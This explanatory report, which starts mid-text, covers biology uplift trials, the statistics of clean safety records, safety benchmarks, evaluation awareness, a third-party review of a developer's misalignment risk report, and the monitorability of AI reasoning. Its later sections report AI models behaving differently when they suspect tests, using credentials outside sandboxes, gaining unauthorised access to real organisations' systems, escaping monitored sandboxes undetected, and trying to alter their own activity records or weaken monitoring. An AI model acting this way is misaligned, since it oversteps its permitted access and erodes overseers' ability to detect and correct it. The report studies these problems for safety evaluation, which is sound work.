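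| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra refused or sidestepped about 16 of the 60 questions. Its score is well below the threshold if those count as wrong and well above it if they count as correct. Leaving them out gives a score of about 86%, so OpenAI's conclusion that the model passed looks right.

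Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI considers two of them possibly saturated. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, and it says laboratory studies may eventually change this.

The Critical level covers models that could help experts create new threats or do all the work alone. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for this level and now has four, in which the model must predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that those for the three new tests were difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts on them. Falling short can rule out the dangerous ability only if a model that could help design a new pathogen would pass these tests, and nobody knows whether it would.

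One of the retired tests shows that a low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less capable overall, had scored 7.6%. Some versions of Astra had also worked out from a label in the test's software that only one protein in each set was correct. A model that knew this should score about 20% by guessing.

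### Trials with experts

Anthropic's automated biology tests were largely saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on expert testers and on uplift trials, which compare how people do with and without a model's help. These trials assessed whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which is a higher threshold than the one for novices.

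In one trial, Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to plan new biological procedures. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet. But Anthropic had said in advance that it would also look for participants who fully succeeded, and its graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work.

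In another test, experts wrote detailed laboratory instructions for a difficult virology task, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop the procedure from working. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose average was above both limits. But if a later model's users averaged three critical failures, Anthropic would now regard that result as reassuring. The company's reason is that even a few critical failures would stop someone in a real laboratory. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had set the lower limit before it had results.

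The trial is also weak evidence about whether models are improving, because the groups had different amounts of time. Users of Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical failures, users of Opus 4.6 had three days, and users of Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so time could explain the whole pattern, including why Opus 4.6 users had more failures than Opus 4.5 users.

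### Trials with novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices solve computer-based biology problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer tasks, each with or without AI. The longest allowed up to 13 hours.

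Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI also beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks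 or use the equipment.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many completed the three core ones. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

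The other results suggest that AI did help a little. People with AI were more successful at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

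| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new procedures | 20 experts | Written plans | About twice the score, but no clear success |
| Anthropic, virology | Experts | Written instructions | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |

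Judging by the question sets, AI should have made a large difference in the laboratory. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group in the Active Site trial to finish, compared with 12% of the other group. They misjudged both how difficult the work was and how much AI would help.

### Precaution and its critics

The disagreement over saturated biology tests is mostly about what to do when a model passes and nobody knows whether it is dangerous. OpenAI applies the safeguards until better evidence arrives. Critics reply that the tests exaggerate the risk, because novices lack practical skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that good results on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory. This is partly because experts write the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not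 notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because many techniques are easier to learn by watching.

The trial's details don't entirely fit this explanation, though. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Many more failed at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysing genetic sequences at a computer. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task. Their mistakes were therefore part of the obstacle at one of the hardest steps, and later models may make fewer of them. Anthropic is also unsure how much tacit knowledge matters. Most experts it surveyed thought it important, but some said people overstate it as a barrier.

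A small effect on novices also doesn't rule out a larger effect on people who already have laboratory skills and could spot a model's errors. The trial could have missed a real benefit even among novices, since it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds that a participant would complete the core tasks.

Even so, the trial changed opinion in a way that question sets had not. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results, although by then they had also seen one another's forecasts. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The 2025 trial's estimate for a typical task was well below a fivefold increase, even at the top of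 its margin of error.

Few researchers have run trials on this scale. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter. Hong and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and others, on the shortage of research into whether models that do well on benchmarks make people better at physical laboratory work.

A developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't run an eight-week laboratory trial on each one. By the time the Active Site results came out in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already released newer models than the ones most participants had used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Precaution is therefore reasonable for a model that passes the question sets, because a mistaken release could do far more harm than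 an unnecessary safeguard. But safeguards also block legitimate research, and a developer that never repeats the trials will have no evidence to justify relaxing its safeguards.

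## Whether tests of behaviour can show that a model is safe

A model with dangerous abilities may still be safe to release if it doesn't use them. When developers can no longer rule out such abilities, they have to rely more on evidence about how their models behave, which is harder to get. An agent that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can break into networks like that one. A single refusal is little evidence of safety, because developers need to show that the agent will refuse for every user and in every task, including tasks nobody has thought of.

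Evaluators may send a model harmful requests, try to talk it out of its safety rules, or give it work that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, and then count how often it misbehaves. These tests saturate when models almost never fail, but the remaining failures matter much more than the last few points on a test of ability. An improvement from 98% to 99% is small on a mathematics test, but on a safety test it halves the failures, and a model with millions of users may still fail many thousands of times.

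### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. A model that fails 1% of the time would almost never manage it, so the test rules out a rate that high. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would manage it in 37% of such tests, so the test can't rule out that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time. For *n* trials, that means solving

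(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
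| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be anywhere below this limit, including zero. But to claim that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure.

Perfect scores are also a poor way to rank models by safety. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass a 1,000-trial test without a failure 90% of the time. A model that fails ten times as often would do so 37% of the time, so both could easily get perfect scores.

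The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader detects every failure. A thousand trials may consist of ten scenarios, each run a hundred times. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the trials resemble real use. Observing a model refuse a thousand single harmful questions doesn't put an upper bound on how often it will exceed its instructions during a ten-hour programming task.

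### Safety scores that follow capability

Even a large and realistic test may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by examining whether models' scores on safety benchmarks simply followed their general capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and put all the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

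Two tests that researchers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model follows its operators' goals, correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as those tests were. The alignment tests' correlations with the amount of computing power used in training were almost the same.

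If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They advise makers of safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability, because intuition is a poor guide to which correlations will be high.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a better score is weak evidence that safety work has succeeded. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, because more capable models may cause fewer accidents, and developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a test that measured nothing would have one too. The models they tested are long out of date, and MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena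 mostly measure which answers people like, but the method is still useful for checking new benchmarks.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 safety benchmarks with the way engineers assess risk. Engineers estimate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Most of the benchmarks measure neither well. For 79% of them, the main or only measure is the share of trials that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

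Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known risks, using prompts prepared in advance. Another 33 test for new variants of known risks, and only two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. About two-thirds of the benchmarks test single exchanges rather than longer conversations or tasks.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by how often that category comes up in real use:

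exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
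| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column follows from the formula. The paper's figures of about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content don't match its own inputs, but its general point still holds with the corrected figures. The model fails to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as requests about self-harm, yet users would encounter about 800 times as many failures involving sexual content as failures involving self-harm.

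The formula treats every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, although a supportive reply is often a good answer to someone who mentions self-harm. It also ignores severity, even though 11 bad answers about self-harm may do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

Yu and colleagues account for severity in a trial benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers. In the most serious category, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation gives ChatGPT 59% of the users and Claude 3%. A public health official might need that figure, but it's a poor guide to which model is safer for one teenager. The estimate also depends on an assumed number of conversations per month and on an AI grader that agreed exactly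 with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

Benchmark makers can fairly reply to the complaint about known risks that nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has imagined, and that car makers run crash tests even though some accidents will be of a new kind. The complaint is strongest against people who treat a good score as proof of general safety. Only 34% of the benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they leave out, and adding one to the rest would take very little work.

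Different safety tests may also rank models differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li (2026) catalogued 40 tests of agents' behaviour and compared how models ranked on different aspects of safety. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was only 0.10. This doesn't prove that the rankings really conflict, but a developer who cites one of these tests hasn't shown that its model is safer overall.

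### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Even when the tasks are realistic, it could undermine the assumption that the trials resemble real use, because a model might behave well only when it judges that it is being tested.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

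The 96% figure makes a clean record much harder to interpret, but it doesn't measure deception. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that knows it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. In the worst case, the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and only the other 4% of trials would be informative. A thousand clean trials would then provide only as much evidence as 40, and the highest failure rate compatible with them would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. Even that assumes the model was not suspicious in the remaining 40 trials, when it may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

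There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are monitored. AISI found that they sometimes do. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, although writing less isn't misbehaviour.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own tests of Mythos 5.2. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But it also reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more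 often than other recent Claude models did, and said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 could therefore come from a greater tendency to suspect tests. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since Opus 5.5 did about as well while apparently voicing less suspicion. Unvoiced suspicion would be harder to account for.

Believing that it is in a test could also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the environment online. A model that believed this description might do things it wouldn't knowingly do to real organisations. If so, some bad results in simulations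 exaggerate how badly a model would behave in ordinary use, while others may understate it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers rarely rely on one test to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines many kinds of evidence to assess the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of mid-July. The previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

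The argument's eight main claims include Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and that the expected harm from the bad behaviour it already knows about is low. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across all its behaviour without anyone having noticed. It relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from models that misbehave only in particular circumstances.

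Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that it hasn't missed severe, general misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It says each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

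The combination deserves more confidence if no single flaw could defeat several of the reasons at once. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but close to one time in ten if both fail because the model recognises tests. This evaluation awareness could weaken the evidence from both the assessment of current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

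METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

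A doctor can likewise think a patient is probably healthy and still consider the tests too poor to show it. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If Anthropic would probably have reached the same rating even if the risk had been higher, the rating adds little evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

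METR's reason for agreeing, that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, will also stop applying once models gain that ability. A good argument based on a model's behaviour would still apply to models that could do serious harm.

The review also has limits, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they assessed the company's evidence independently but ran no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after seeing Anthropic's comments. METR had already reached a similar verdict in its May review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

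### What tests of behaviour do well

Behavioural tests are still very good at refuting claims of safety, because one clear failure can be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

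The result is a poor estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, because 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 35%, and the model was running without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. But it disproves any claim that Mythos 5 reliably stays within the bounds of its task, and it led AISI to stop allowing internet access as standard in these tests.

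Behavioural tests can also show whether a new version is better than an old one. AISI's testers try to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the time this took rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested still had some weakness of this kind, so the test gives good evidence of progress but does not show that any of the models was secure.

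A saturated safety test can still reveal regressions between versions of a model. If one version fails none of 1,000 trials and the next fails 20, something has gone wrong between versions. The developer can conclude this without knowing how closely the trials resemble real use, as long as the test hasn't changed. Zero failures from the new version would be less informative, particularly if that version is better at recognising the test.

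### Evidence from outside the test

Tests before release can't settle how a model will behave afterwards, so researchers also want evidence from real use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, adds two kinds of oversight to pre-release audits: monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

Incidents have the advantage of being real, but a count of them depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access. That scan had missed a set of records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was found only in August, while the company was collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other cases as serious.

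This is reassuring about the records Anthropic searched, but many of them came from testing and training rather than customers. Four cases in 481 million records don't give a failure rate, because most of the records gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing. AISI has a similar problem when it counts attempts to cheat on its evaluations. It improved its detector several times and checked it against known examples, but still describes the counts as lower bounds.

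Faults in safeguards can go unnoticed for just as long. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It could help with evaluation awareness. If researchers could find the internal signal that marks a situation as a test, they could weaken it, run the test again and see whether the model behaved worse. But a signal that usually appears when a model suspects a test may not be the only one, and researchers can't yet predict from a leading model's internals what it will do in every situation. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring what a model writes as it reasons.

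In that kind of monitoring, one AI model usually reviews another's actions, written reasoning, or both. It can stop an agent before it does harm, which a test before release can't do. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness of many of the techniques is still poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

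One of those properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without doing so. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had previously tested got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when asked to, though they still struggled to do this over very long texts. 凤凰网 notes that AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

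AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

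These figures are compatible with Anthropic's much lower 3.1%. AISI used a version of the model with its safeguards switched off and instructed it to escape, so it was mainly measuring what the model could do. Anthropic was measuring how often the model crossed a boundary during its tasks. Both measurements matter to a developer that relies on monitoring, because monitoring is meant for the occasions when a model's usual good behaviour fails.

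OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is significantly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Some of its agents tried to alter records of their own activity or weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' reasoning to keep getting harder. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
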